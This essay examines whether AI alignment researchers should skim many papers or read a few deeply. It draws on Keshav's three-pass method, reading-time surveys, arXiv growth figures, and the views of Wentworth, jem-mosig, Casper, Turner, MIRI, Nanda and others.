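# Reading widely or deeply: literature scanning as a research habit in AI alignment

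## What it means to scan the literature, and what it costs

Literature scanning means looking briefly at many research papers across a wide range of subjects, usually at the title and abstract and sometimes at the introduction and conclusion. Deep reading means studying a single paper closely enough to reconstruct its argument or repeat its experiment. Triage is the quick decision to drop a paper, skim it or read it in full. Nearly every researcher does some scanning and some deep reading, but researchers disagree about how much of each to do, and those in AI alignment have argued about it more openly than most.

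Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Researchers often call the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has not yet agreed on its basic concepts, methods and problems. A newcomer therefore can't rely on a textbook to learn what to read next, as a student of organic chemistry can, and has to choose how to search before knowing whether the useful idea is in machine learning, decision theory, neuroscience or somewhere else.

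### Breadth-first and depth-first

Computer scientists distinguish two orders in which a program can explore a branching set of options. In breadth-first search, the program looks at every option one step away, then every option two steps away, and so on. In depth-first search, it follows one option to the next until the branch ends, then backs up to the last fork and tries another branch. If every step takes the same effort, breadth-first search finds the nearest solution first, but its list of options still to explore grows very fast. Depth-first search keeps that list short, but it may spend a long time on a branch that contains no solution.

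If each paper cites 40 others and no paper is cited twice, 1,640 papers lie within two steps of any starting point. A breadth-first reader glances at the nearest 40 before reading any of them closely. A depth-first reader picks one, works through it, then does the same with the reference it depends on most.

The analogy is incomplete because a program goes further only by moving along the chain, while a reader can also go deeper into the same paper, from the abstract to the figures to the proofs, which takes most of the time. Someone can follow citations a long way while reading only abstracts.

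In practice, people mix breadth-first and depth-first reading. Researchers interviewed for *LitForager* (2025), which examines how people search for literature, described skimming a paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion to judge its relevance, then evaluating the methodology of the relevant papers. This is breadth-first search with heavy pruning, since they discard most papers after the skim. One researcher starts with surveys or seminal papers when a field is completely new.

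### The three passes

In *How to Read a Paper*, Keshav (2016), a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, recommends reading a paper in up to three passes instead of once from beginning to end, and deciding after each pass whether to continue. Many alignment researchers have probably seen the method in a lightly edited copy on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the field's discussion takes place.

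The first pass takes five to ten minutes. The reader carefully reads the title, abstract and introduction, then only the section headings, then the conclusions, and finally skims the references for familiar ones. Keshav's own text also includes a glance at any mathematics to see what theory the work rests on. Afterwards the reader should be able to answer the "five Cs": what category of paper it is, what its context is (the related papers and theories), whether its assumptions look correct, what it contributes, and whether it is clearly written. The LessWrong copy adds a test in which the reader guesses the conclusion before reading it. A wrong guess on a relevant topic is a reason to continue.

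A course page from the Open University applies the five Cs to Keshav's article. The article's category is an experience report, and its context is a list of web resources, with no bibliography of academic papers. Its stated assumptions are that researchers spend a great deal of time reading and that the skill is rarely taught. The exercise shows roughly how much a first pass can yield, but it also exposes a weakness in the support for the method. Keshav recommends the three passes based on years of personal use and reports no trial of them, so the timings are one practitioner's estimates.

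The second pass takes up to an hour. The reader skips details such as proofs but studies the figures, checks for labelled axes and error bars, notes unfamiliar terms, and marks references to follow up. Afterwards, the reader should be able to summarise the paper's main point and the evidence for it to someone else. Keshav considers this enough for an interesting paper outside one's own speciality. Sometimes the reader still doesn't understand the paper, because the terminology is new, the writing is bad, or it is late at night. The reader can then set the paper aside, return to it after some background reading, or keep going.

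The third pass is deep reading in the full sense. The reader tries to re-create the work by starting from the same assumptions, attempting the argument or designing the experiment, and comparing the result with the paper. The differences reveal the paper's clever steps and hidden assumptions. The goal is to be able to reconstruct the paper's whole structure from memory and name its strong and weak points, including missing citations and flaws in the analysis. Keshav allows "many hours" for a beginner and more than an hour or two for an experienced reader. The LessWrong copy gives four or five hours for a beginner and about one hour for an experienced reader.

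That copy also adds a "zeroth pass" before the others, which is browsing to find papers in the first place. The advice is to keep up a high throughput of candidates that might be both relevant and insightful, to follow citations from paper to paper, and to look outside one's own field. Keshav's instructions for a literature survey instead narrow the search to the core of a field. The reader searches for three to five recent, highly cited papers, skims them, looks in their bibliographies for shared citations and recurring names, and then goes through the recent proceedings of the conferences where those people publish. This procedure depends on the field having a core that its members agree on, which a pre-paradigmatic field lacks.

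### A month of reading

The hypothetical month below illustrates how much time such a reading routine would take. Its quantities are in line with what advocates of wide skimming recommend, and it allows four and a half hours for a third pass, the figure for a beginner.

| Kind of reading | Papers | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract only | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| First pass | 20 | 7.5 | 150 |
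| Second pass | 4 | 60 | 240 |
| Third pass | 1 | 270 | 270 |
| All reading | | | 860 |

The total is a little over 14 hours. Taking one paper through all three passes requires 337.5 minutes, so in the same time a researcher could read about two and a half papers that thoroughly.

Reading a hundred abstracts takes less time than a single third pass. On these assumptions, a reader who gave up scanning altogether, both abstracts and first passes, would save 350 minutes a month, enough to read one more paper in full. The calculation doesn't show whether glancing at 100 papers is worth more than understanding one more thoroughly.

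The time required also depends on the reader. Someone who needs only an hour for a third pass would finish the same monthly mix in 650 minutes, or could use that time to read five papers in full. Deep reading gets faster with experience, but a two-minute abstract can't be read much faster. On time alone, scanning therefore looks more worthwhile for a beginner than for an experienced reader, though a beginner may also get less out of each abstract.

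### The size of the flow

A hundred abstracts a month is a tiny sample. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that authors post without waiting for a journal), doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 by September 2026, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew even faster, rising more than sixfold over those last two years, according to Avasthi (2026).

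Boboris attributes part of the rise to AI tools that speed up some research work. On October 1, 2026, arXiv responded with a cap, which Boboris calls a stopgap. In a post criticising the policy, Avasthi explains that each submitter may send in two papers per calendar month and have three under consideration at once, and that rejected papers count towards the limit. The cap applies only to the person who submits, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having different members submit. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

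Reading October's abstracts alone, at two minutes each, would take about 1,400 hours, close to a full working month for nine people. Even a narrower range, the arXiv library behind the paper-finding tool in *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026), holds 148,150 new papers from the 13 months to October 2026, or about 11,400 a month. Reading only those abstracts would still occupy more than two people full time. Shah (2026), in *An Epidemic of Writing, a Famine of Reading*, describes how generative AI has made text almost free to produce, while people's capacity to read it has not changed.

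Even the most dedicated skimmer looks at only a few hundred items from the literature, which a search engine, a feed, a colleague or a language model has already selected. The value of scanning depends heavily on that selection.

### How much scientists read

The fullest counts of scientists' reading come from surveys that began in 1977. *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use* (Tenopir, King and colleagues, 2015) reports the 2012 round, which received 877 responses from five US universities. Faculty members estimated that they had read an average of 20.66 articles in the previous month (the median was 15) and had spent an average of 32 minutes on the most recent one. Together, these averages give roughly 11 hours of reading a month. The figure of 20.66 is more precise than the data justify, because the counts are self-reported and fewer than 8% of the faculty replied.

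In 1977 science and social science faculty reported about 150 readings a year at 48 minutes each. By 2012 the comparable group reported about 264 at 31 minutes. The number of readings had grown by three quarters, but the implied reading time had risen only from about 120 hours a year to 135, because faculty spent less time on each article. Most of the change had happened by 2005, after which both the number of readings and the time per reading levelled off. Tenopir and colleagues suggest that half an hour may be close to the shortest time in which anyone can read an article productively.

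These numbers mostly leave out scanning. The questionnaire counted an article as read only if the researcher went past the title and abstract into the body, so the hundred abstracts in the example month would have counted as zero articles read. As Scientific American pointed out, this means the questionnaire cannot show whether researchers were skimming more than before.

A later survey hints at how long the zeroth pass takes. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 1,450 researchers, and Times Higher Education's *Do researchers trust each other’s work?* (2019) reported that in an average week they read 5.4 articles, spending five hours and 18 minutes reading and another four hours and eight minutes searching for articles. Respondents found 51% of what they read useful, down from 56% in 2013. Elsevier sells tools for finding papers and profits from the impression that researchers have too much to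 read, so its figures deserve some suspicion. But if they are roughly right, the 14-hour budget above leaves out a lot of search time. Some of that time is presumably spent scanning, since people look at abstracts while they search, but following citations and trying out keywords takes time too.

Researchers must fit these hours into a busy week. Fewer than half have enough time for research, according to *Elsevier's global survey of 3,000 researchers* (2025). Both reading counts also predate the use of language models as reading aids. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed the ChatGPT use of 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing together accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

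### What the reading is for

How researchers should divide their reading time depends on why they are reading. One purpose is to find out whether somebody has already done the work they plan to do. This requires thorough coverage of a narrow area, because one missed paper can make a project redundant, but a first pass is often enough to recognise the overlap. Another purpose is to check a claim before building on it. For this, reading another hundred abstracts can't replace a second or third pass through the paper that makes the claim.

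The third purpose is finding ideas, and the dispute among alignment researchers over how to read is mainly about this purpose. A reader looking for ideas cannot know in advance which paper will help or how much of it they will need to read. Triage is also harder because relevance depends on the reader. *KnowMe Paper Radar* gives the example of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a language model consults documents before it answers. A reader can often tell from the title and abstract whether a paper improves the technique, applies it or merely mentions it, but a researcher who designs retrieval methods and an engineer looking for applications may still keep different papers from the same list.

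In the 2012 survey, 55% of scientists said that the last article they had read inspired new thinking, and 24% said that it had narrowed, broadened or changed the focus of their work. Only 6% said that it had made them question that work. They had all read past the abstract, for 32 minutes on average, so we can't tell from the survey whether two minutes would have done as well.

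## The case for skimming many papers

Advocates of skimming think two minutes with an abstract can be worthwhile even if the reader never opens the paper. In alignment, the most direct statement of this view accompanies the LessWrong copy of Keshav's guide. The gears to ascension, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, edited that copy with 1stuserhere and lastuserhere and posted it in early 2023 in the series *Stuff I found online*. Keshav was writing for researchers who already spend hundreds of hours a year on papers, but the LessWrong editors also wanted to reach people who read hardly any.

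In the editors' experience, people who have read many papers shallowly, as well as some deeply, understand the "manifold" of a field (roughly, which approaches exist, which are close to each other, and where the gaps are) much better than people who only read deeply. The editors agree that key papers need deep reading, but think that reading many papers gives a wider view of the field and that even low-quality papers help build intuition. They think this is especially true of pre-paradigmatic fields such as alignment. They advise researchers to read "dozens to hundreds of abstracts a month", and to take tens of papers through a first pass and at least a few through a second.

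The editors compare people who do both kinds of reading with people who do only one, so their observation doesn't show that an hour of skimming is more useful than an hour of deep reading. People who do both may read more overall, or have been in the field longer. The editors offer no data to distinguish between these explanations.

For someone who reads no papers, a few hours of skimming only has to be a better use of time than whatever they would have done instead, not better than deep reading. In the discussion under *nod posts* (2023), a LessWrong post that called the three-pass advice common knowledge, the post's author said they read no academic papers because papers were neither fun nor the best use of time. Another commenter read a lot but almost no papers, and blamed poor access and a lack of tools for finding them. The gears to ascension replied that the guide was meant to make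 skimming seem like less work to people who put papers off because they thought they had to read them from start to finish. The same comments include requests for well-selected, diverse papers, probably found with AI help, and for alignment researchers to skim work outside their own part of the field.

*on not reading papers*, another LessWrong post, describes how a working scientist gets through so many papers. The scientist reads the title and predicts the abstract, then reads the abstract and predicts the main results, and so on, stopping as soon as a prediction is right. According to the post, skimming 100 papers a month might be possible, but reading them is not. The method depends on good predictions, and the character who defends it in the post's imaginary dialogue learned to make them by first reading many papers very carefully. Beginners can't skip papers this way because their guesses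 are mostly wrong.

One commenter objected that abstracts often make claims for which the paper has extraordinarily poor evidence. The post's author replied that readers should treat an abstract as a statement of what its authors believe, and do much more work before believing it themselves. Knowing what the authors believe is enough for someone collecting ideas to try, since even a false claim can suggest a useful experiment.

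### Knowing what others in the field don't

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, makes a different argument for breadth. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth (2021) quotes Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, as saying that most people who try to go where nobody has gone before end up going in the most obvious direction, which everyone else has already tried. To avoid this, Wentworth recommends using knowledge, or a combination of knowledge, that the rest of the field lacks. He drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory to think about agency, and mentions others who rely on category theory or model theory, two branches of abstract mathematics. He also lists evolutionary biology and user interface design as rich sources.

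Wentworth calls this using one's "Pareto frontier", an idea developed earlier in *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* (2019). A person is on the Pareto frontier for two skills if nobody else is at least as good at both and better at one. Becoming the world's best at either proteomics (the large-scale study of proteins) or macroeconomic modelling is very hard. It is much easier to become good enough at both that nobody beats you on the two together, which makes you the best-qualified person for problems that need both.

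The argument depends on how quickly the number of possible combinations of specialties grows. With 100 specialties, Wentworth counts 10,000 pairs, a million triples and about 10^30 combinations of any size. The first two figures are too high because they count different orderings separately, so statistics with gerontology and gerontology with statistics are two pairs. There are 4,950 distinct pairs and 161,700 distinct triples. The last figure is right, because 2^100 is about 1.27 × 10^30. There are still far more combinations than researchers, so most have nobody working on them.

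Many combinations of skills have little use. Wentworth's example is table tennis and sprinting, which few interesting problems require together. Being on the Pareto frontier is also worth little if other people close to it have only slightly different mixes of the same skills. *The Pareto Best and the Curse of Doom* (2024) gives a gloomier account of how scarce useful combinations are, describing promising areas where nothing gets done because nobody has the right mix of seemingly basic skills.

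Wentworth's argument is in tension with the LessWrong editors' advice. If all alignment researchers skim the same hundred popular abstracts each month, they may all get a better overview of the field, but none of them learns anything the others don't. A commenter on jem-mosig's *Paper reading as a Cargo Cult* (2022), an essay that criticises reading groups, instead recommends "uncorrelated knowledge", such as contract law, economic history, psychotherapy and anthropology, but worries that even these may be too obvious. Another commenter says that it is more important for team members to read papers that no colleague has read, yet many research groups give new members a folder of 30 or more PDFs that everyone else already knows.

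### Four claims

The case for skimming as a source of ideas combines several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

1. New ideas come from combining distant sources. In *Study Guide* (2021), Wentworth argues that if a field's own tools were enough to solve a problem, the problem would no longer be one that nobody understands. This is a little too quick, since a problem can also stay open because nobody has pushed the familiar tools far enough. If the claim is right, influential work should draw on unusual combinations of sources more often than ordinary work does.

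2. Nobody can tell in advance which source will be useful. Wentworth values broad surveys of a subject partly because they reveal "unknown unknowns", things a person didn't realise were missing and so would never have looked up. The alternative is to wait for a problem and then search for what it needs, which works whenever the reader can describe the missing idea well enough to find it. For the claim to support skimming, chance encounters have to turn up useful material that a deliberate search would have missed.

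3. A skim leaves a pointer that the reader can follow later. According to Wentworth, the first exposure or two to a topic teaches what kinds of questions and tools it has. The details may fade, but the reader at least remembers what to look up. Even jem-mosig, who thinks that such reading should take up a tiny fraction of a researcher's time, recommends skimming papers regularly to learn what exists and where to look. This is a claim about memory, and it fails if a reader who glanced at an abstract can't recall it years later when the right problem comes up.

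4. Wide reading prevents duplicated work. Wentworth gives avoiding strategies that have already failed as one of two early reasons for reading. One commenter on jem-mosig's essay had tried working without knowing what others had done, and usually ended up "reinventing the wheel poorly in slow motion".

The second claim supports skimming only if the third is also true. If useful papers are unpredictable but readers forget nearly everything they skim, a researcher would do better to learn to search well. The fourth claim can stand without the others, but it gives weaker support to breadth, since thorough coverage of one narrow area should catch most duplication. It could still miss ideas that another discipline has developed under a different name, which is a real danger when a field hasn't settled its vocabulary. Abstracts also describe few failures, because researchers seldom write papers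 about approaches that didn't work. Wentworth's own reading list for newcomers consists largely of forum posts. The commenter who kept reinventing the wheel credits the improvement to critical analysis of the literature, which takes more than a skim.

### A skim that paid off five years later

A comment under jem-mosig's essay gives an unusually detailed example of how skimming can help. Hastings, a LessWrong user who works in medical imaging, describes how a handful of papers read between 2017 and about 2020 helped solve a problem in 2022.

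The papers concern generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two neural networks train against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. CycleGAN, published in 2017, uses this set-up to turn one kind of image into another, such as horses into zebras, without matched pairs of training images. It does this with a "cycle consistency loss", which penalises the system if translating an image there and back doesn't return the original. Hastings skimmed the paper because the pictures looked cool and remembered the concept, but didn't try to reproduce the results because GANs were obnoxious to train.

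In 2018 another group published *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, which contained what Hastings calls the crucial insight for making GANs trainable. It wasn't popular, and Hastings missed it at first. A year later the much better known StyleGAN paper cited it. Hastings read both, mostly forgot StyleGAN, and was impressed enough by the 2018 paper to spend a day or two replicating it. Around 2020 Hastings also read about the writer gwern's experiments generating anime pictures, and began to think large GANs might be trainable after all.

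In 2022, Hastings needed to convert DXA images, the low-dose X-ray scans used to measure bone density, into matching ordinary radiographs, which is exactly the kind of problem CycleGAN solves. The published CycleGAN code was very unstable, as Hastings had expected. But Hastings remembered that the 2018 paper gave strong theoretical support for gradient penalties, which discourage the discriminator from reacting too sharply to small changes in an image. The old replication code still worked, so Hastings added a cycle consistency loss to it, and the combined code translated the images.

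Breadth supplied the first and last links in this chain. The 2017 skim gave Hastings a description of the problem that CycleGAN solves, which was enough to recognise a match in 2022. Finding the 2018 paper also took breadth, but less directly, since Hastings missed it when it came out and found it only by following a citation from a famous paper. Making the method work took depth. Hastings had skimmed CycleGAN and had its authors' code, but couldn't get a usable result without the training method from the paper replicated in 2019.

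The story supports the third claim better than the second. CycleGAN was well known enough that a search for ways to translate unpaired images would probably have found it in 2022, so the skim may have saved only an afternoon. The 2018 paper would have been harder to pick out from other work on unstable GANs, and Hastings benefited from having already read and reimplemented it.

It is also one success that a researcher remembered and chose to tell. Hastings had to read "so many papers" to find three that were useful for this problem, but doesn't say how many, so the yield per paper is unknown. Hastings thinks the rest may help with the next obstacle. Hastings also doubts that reading the most hyped GAN papers would lead to an important result about GANs, but found that it worked well for someone in an adjacent field, because a flagship paper eventually cited the obscure insight. By the same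 reasoning, Hastings expects alignment researchers to gain more from reading groups in distantly related subjects than from alignment reading groups.

Hastings was collecting tools for an engineering problem, and admits that this kind of reading seems less relevant at first to fundamental conceptual work. Hastings offers Einstein as a counterexample, since he also gathered tools on the way to general relativity. But by jem-mosig's account, Einstein learned differential geometry after realising that he needed it for the theory, so he was reading to answer a question.

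### How much breadth a skim can give

Wentworth has tried something close to pure scanning. *Exercises in Comprehensive Information Gathering* (2020) describes reading every title in five years of the journal Nature, along with any abstracts that sounded new or interesting, over about a week of evenings. Wentworth looked up unfamiliar acronyms only after they had appeared several times, and by the end could place most articles in context, follow a typical conference talk in many fields and ask researchers "not-too-embarrassing" questions. A whole archive is still a biased sample, but its biases are easy to guess because the reader takes every title rather than whatever a feed offers. These benefits are worth a week of evenings, though Wentworth does not list research ideas among them.

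Wentworth's *Study Guide* recommends "breadth over depth" in acquiring tools for alignment, but through university courses, textbooks and practice in more than a dozen subjects rather than through skimming papers. Readers need enough depth to recognise a problem where a tool might apply and try it in a quick and dirty way. Wentworth needed three textbooks and two courses to learn linear algebra well, then took two more courses on linear systems. If each course took 100 hours, the four together took as long as reading 12,000 abstracts at two minutes each, or 100 abstracts a month for ten years.

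The researcher Wentworth has in mind can therefore use statistical mechanics, while someone who has skimmed 50 abstracts on it may only know that it exists. Skimming can still help that person choose which course to take next. Wentworth also suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them. This habit could help a skimmer decide which abstracts to spend more time on, but trying a tool requires knowing how it works, and that information is rarely in an abstract.

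A commenter on the *Study Guide* thinks even Wentworth's version of breadth should include studying one or two small topics in extreme depth. The commenter's example is the theory of formal languages, which classifies sets of strings by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them. Someone who knows the theory well enough starts to see every file as a program that runs on the software that opens it, and can estimate from the file format how much control an attacker could gain. The commenter doubts that people who study only the basics get such shifts in perspective, and warns that they may learn not to look at the details.

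## The case for reading few papers closely, or thinking first

Researchers who doubt the value of skimming disagree about what to do instead. Some would study a narrow subject closely. Others would work on a problem before reading about it, or read only when they have a question to answer. People often conflate these positions, and jem-mosig's essay *Paper reading as a Cargo Cult* contains elements of each.

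### Dense knowledge

jem-mosig thinks many reading groups are cargo cults, meaning that they copy the outward form of research without the part that makes it work. The criticism is based on jem-mosig's view that a discovery is usually a short series of small steps from things that are widely known. The discovery looks obvious to the discoverer and strange to everyone else because the discoverer starts from a combination of facts that nobody else knows, even though other people know each fact. The discoverer also has "dense knowledge" of that combination. jem-mosig never defines dense knowledge, except to say in a footnote that it isn't a collection of facts.

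In one of the essay's examples, physicists already knew most of the laws of electricity and magnetism when James Clerk Maxwell noticed a slight inconsistency and corrected it with one small term. The corrected equations described a wave that travels at the speed of light, so they explained classical optics as well. Someone who had only skimmed the laws would probably have missed the inconsistency. Wentworth also values rare combinations of knowledge, which, like noticing inconsistencies, require more than reading abstracts.

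jem-mosig warns that an idea that seems obvious to its inventor and strange to everyone else may simply be wrong. Two of the essay's examples, Maxwell's correction and continental drift, are odd ideas that turned out to be right. Without a count of the odd ideas that failed, we can't use them to estimate how often such ideas succeed.

Members of a reading group put papers on a list and vote, everyone reads the winner, and the group discusses whatever somebody doesn't understand. jem-mosig sees some merit in the discussion, but thinks voting usually selects the most mainstream paper, which steers members towards directions most other people are already pursuing.

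This can happen even if every member likes unusual papers. Suppose five people each nominate a paper from their own speciality, somebody adds a famous paper, and each person has two votes. If each person votes for their own nomination and the famous paper, the famous paper gets five votes and the others get one each.

Popular papers can still be useful. Hastings found an obscure training method through a famous paper that cited it. jem-mosig accepts that reading popular papers helps people keep up with their field, but thinks they can do that without reading every one in detail. On this view, a group that votes on what to read ends up closely reading papers it should only skim.

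### Fifty papers in one subfield

Stephen Casper, who wrote *Deep Dives* while a PhD student at MIT, recommends a more practical way to gain depth. The reader gets a broad view of a field from surveys and reading lists, chooses a niche subfield, and reads 50 or more of its papers at about one a day, taking notes on their methods and contributions. The reader then completes a capstone project, such as a research proposal, a survey paper or a usable code repository. Casper thinks readers who do this come to understand the subfield about as well as people already working in it, and he knows of no better way to get ideas for future projects.

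Reading 50 papers with Keshav's first and second passes would take about 56 hours, or four months of the 14-hour monthly reading budget described earlier. Adding a third pass for each would bring a beginner's total to about 281 hours. Casper's pace and style of note-taking suggest that he reads at a level closer to the second pass, so the depth comes mainly from staying with one subject. At the end, the reader may not be able to reconstruct any single paper, but should know how the 50 related ones fit together.

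Casper and jem-mosig both favour depth, but they expect different things from it. Understanding a subfield about as well as its members do should help a reader find the next project in an active line of work. But the members share that knowledge, so it seems less likely to reveal something they have all missed, unless the reader brings in knowledge from elsewhere.

One commenter on *Deep Dives* would choose the capstone project before reading anything, and stay willing to change it, because they find it hard to learn things well without a purpose. Casper, who advocates depth, became a regular scanner after several deep dives, with a good knowledge of one area to judge titles by. Casper now tries to read at least one paper a day that would otherwise have gone unread, and checks the new titles in arXiv's artificial intelligence category every weekday. That daily list has become much longer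 since then.

### Thinking before reading

Other researchers want people to attempt a problem before learning what others have written about it. They worry mainly about anchoring, in which a person's later thinking stays too close to the first ideas they encounter.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, once described starting a project by staring at the problem and ignoring existing thinking as much as possible. Turner would ask what was confusing about the problem and what a solution would look like, try concrete examples, and make strong simplifying assumptions before paring them down. Once Turner had an idea, the next step was to look for situations where it would fail. If the same confusion kept returning, Turner took this as a sign of missing background knowledge and looked it up.

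Turner expected existing work to be confused and unhelpful, and thought this was reasonable in a field as young as alignment but not in physics or abstract algebra. Turner assumed the same about philosophy, and decided almost instantly that "responsibility for outcomes" has no simple core concept, without looking at the many papers on it. A reader who dismisses a literature without reading it never sees the arguments that could have shown the dismissal to be wrong. Turner has since added a note saying that the description is no longer accurate as of 2024, and that its examples aren't necessarily good ways to do research.

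The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, has a different reason for putting thinking first. Its *Alignment Research Field Guide*, written for local research groups, warns against thinking of research as "study, then contribute". People who think this way try to absorb as much information as possible. Since there is always more to learn, they can't tell when they know enough to begin.

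MIRI recommends that researchers write down questions about what they don't know how to do, choose the most interesting one, and refine claims about it until they are definitely true or false. It suggests that anyone who can't think of a question say "excellent, I must know how to solve the whole problem" and describe the solution until they get stuck. Researchers then go back to the papers when their questions require it. MIRI also hopes that researchers who start from their own questions will explore more of the field than a hundred people who share the same assumptions. It doesn't object to reading for an overview, as long as readers keep track of what they personally can't yet do.

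A commenter on jem-mosig's essay goes further and proposes "strategic ignorance", deliberately avoiding some popular papers or subfields. The commenter's example is the old belief that nobody could train deep neural networks end to end, because the training signal fades as it passes back through the layers. Someone unaware of this belief might have tried. Another commenter remembers Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advising new graduate students to spend months on a problem before reading the literature.

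In reply, a commenter argued that new papers shouldn't harm a well-calibrated reader, who would give each claim only the weight its evidence deserves. This is a weak answer because people who worry about anchoring doubt that they can read so impartially. The experience of the commenter who kept reinventing existing ideas is a better reason to doubt the advice to think first, though it is only one person's experience.

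Attempting a problem before reading about it may help with learning even if the attempt produces nothing new. Wentworth spent a month of a first-year winter break looking for an efficient algorithm for 3-SAT, a logic problem that is NP-complete, so a fast solution would also give fast solutions to a huge class of other problems. Wentworth didn't find one, but later found the standard proofs much easier to appreciate because they used familiar ideas from that attempt. Wentworth also spent years building models of financial markets, and in the process rederived most of a 1950s economic theory of equilibrium, along with some useful pieces that weren't in the textbooks. Reading a textbook first would have been much quicker, but Wentworth says the more advanced theory would then have been harder to understand.

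### Do people who think alone think differently?

Newcomers to alignment mostly start with similar ideas, according to *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (Wentworth, 2022). This weakens one argument for thinking first, which is that people who haven't read the same papers will have different ideas. Wentworth guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. People with a more theoretical background tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what people want from how they behave. Wentworth's own first idea was of this kind. Wentworth estimates that most newcomers take about five years to get from such an idea to plausibly useful work.

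These figures are impressions, and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, calls the ideas reasonable directions that are really whole research topics. But if most newcomers arrive at the same idea unaided, avoiding the alignment literature hasn't made them independent of one another, whether or not the idea is good. Their shared training in machine learning may already have anchored them.

Wentworth thinks newcomers progress faster by looking for problems in their own plans, arguing with peers and moving on to new plans. In a summer training programme, participants also practised predicting what Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, would object to. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, worried that too many people had learned to imagine Yudkowsky's objections, which had pushed them to think in a crude version of his terms. Wentworth replied that participants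 had kept the imagined critics' views separate from their own and could disagree with them.

Radford Neal, another commenter, thought a flawed objection would be easier to question in a paper than in a conversation with a mentor. If he is right, avoiding papers does little to protect a newcomer from such objections when they regularly ask senior researchers which ideas are worth pursuing.

A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Should you familiarize yourself with the literature before writing an EA Forum post?*, includes a statistical argument for letting people read different things. In a machine learning method called bagging, programmers train many classifiers on different subsets of the data and combine their outputs. The combination often does better than one complex model trained on all the data. Similarly, a group whose members have each read a different small part of the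 literature might do better than a group whose members have all read the same papers.

The analogy works only if the crowd members' errors tend to cancel out. Someone in the same discussion imagines a crowd estimating the weight of a large object that only a few experts know is hollow. Everyone else will guess too high, and more guesses won't fix the average. Another participant thinks most uninformed posts miss key considerations in the same way, rather than being creative. Wentworth's newcomers would also make a poor crowd, since so many of them start with the same idea.

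### Reading when there is a question

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, disagrees with MIRI's advice in almost every case, though the two have a good deal in common. Like MIRI, he rejects the plan of learning linear algebra, probability theory, computational complexity and machine learning before thinking about alignment. He thinks researchers should have questions almost immediately, and that one of the first things they should do then is find and read the existing research. He makes reading the default, whereas MIRI lets researchers read when they feel the need.

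Rohin Shah accepts that reading existing research first has drawbacks. People who work from first principles try many approaches that fail, which teaches them why things are as they are. Once they have read the answer, they can't discover it for themselves, and they may accept a bad technique whose flaws they would have found on their own. But Shah thinks working from first principles takes so much time that it is almost never worthwhile, and that readers can learn to spot flaws by identifying and questioning each assumption in an argument. Someone whose only aim was to understand a subject as well as possible should read no existing research on it, but most researchers have another aim and will give up some understanding to reach it much sooner.

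The two sides therefore differ partly over what else a researcher could have achieved in the same hours. A researcher on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the example of spending two weeks struggling towards a solution that the right review article would have provided in an afternoon. This is a strong argument when such an article exists and the researcher can find it, but if nobody has properly described the problem yet, an afternoon of reading may yield nothing.

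In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, advises beginners in the field, which studies what happens inside neural networks. He recommends that they spend at most one month of full-time learning, about 200 hours, on the basics, covering them breadth-first and writing code as well as reading. They then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, before moving on to research sprints of one or two weeks. The projects show beginners what they don't know and why it is worth learning. Nanda often sees academic types make the mistake of reading papers for months before writing any code.

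Nanda recommends a "barbell strategy", putting minimal effort into most papers and a lot into a few. The advice for beginners is to skim summaries and abstracts, but also to read at least one paper in full and work out why its authors wrote it. Nanda recommends language models for both kinds of reading, and for checking whether someone has already done a planned project, which leaves researchers less excuse for repeating work by accident. Newcomers needn't worry much about keeping up with new papers, because most are irrelevant and some popular topics are passing fads. Knowledge of the literature matters more later, when projects become more ambitious.

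Nanda's advice suits a field with quick experiments. When experiments are fast enough, Nanda suggests making a new plot every few minutes, so a beginner who skipped an important paper may find the mistake the same day. A researcher developing a theory of agency gets feedback much more slowly and may need other people's arguments to find out what is wrong with the theory.

A commenter on Nanda's guide asks how a beginner whose literature review turns up no work on a question can tell whether the question is new or merely obvious. A literature search can miss ideas that experts tried and dropped, because few papers report failures, and ideas that experts never thought worth writing down.

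### When to ignore existing work

Kaj Sotala, a writer on LessWrong, noticed that advice such as Turner's and MIRI's would be bad in many other fields. Few people recommend inventing one's own mathematics, and someone who invents their own physics without studying existing physics is likely to become a crank. Alignment's youth is the obvious explanation for the difference, but Sotala pointed out that people should sometimes think for themselves in philosophy too, although it is old, and that even an established science may have open questions that would benefit from a fresh start. Sotala asked how a researcher can know when a fresh start would help.

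Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, would almost always think about a problem first, then read everything other people have done on it, and then combine the two. How long to think depends on how fast the researcher can expect to progress and how far others have probably got. On an open problem that many talented people have worked on for a long time, a newcomer should usually think only long enough to understand why it is hard. On an obscure or recent problem, it makes sense to keep thinking until one is stuck and doesn't expect to get unstuck soon. Kosoy recommends asking, after the reading, what the other researchers understood that one had missed, and how they came to understand it.

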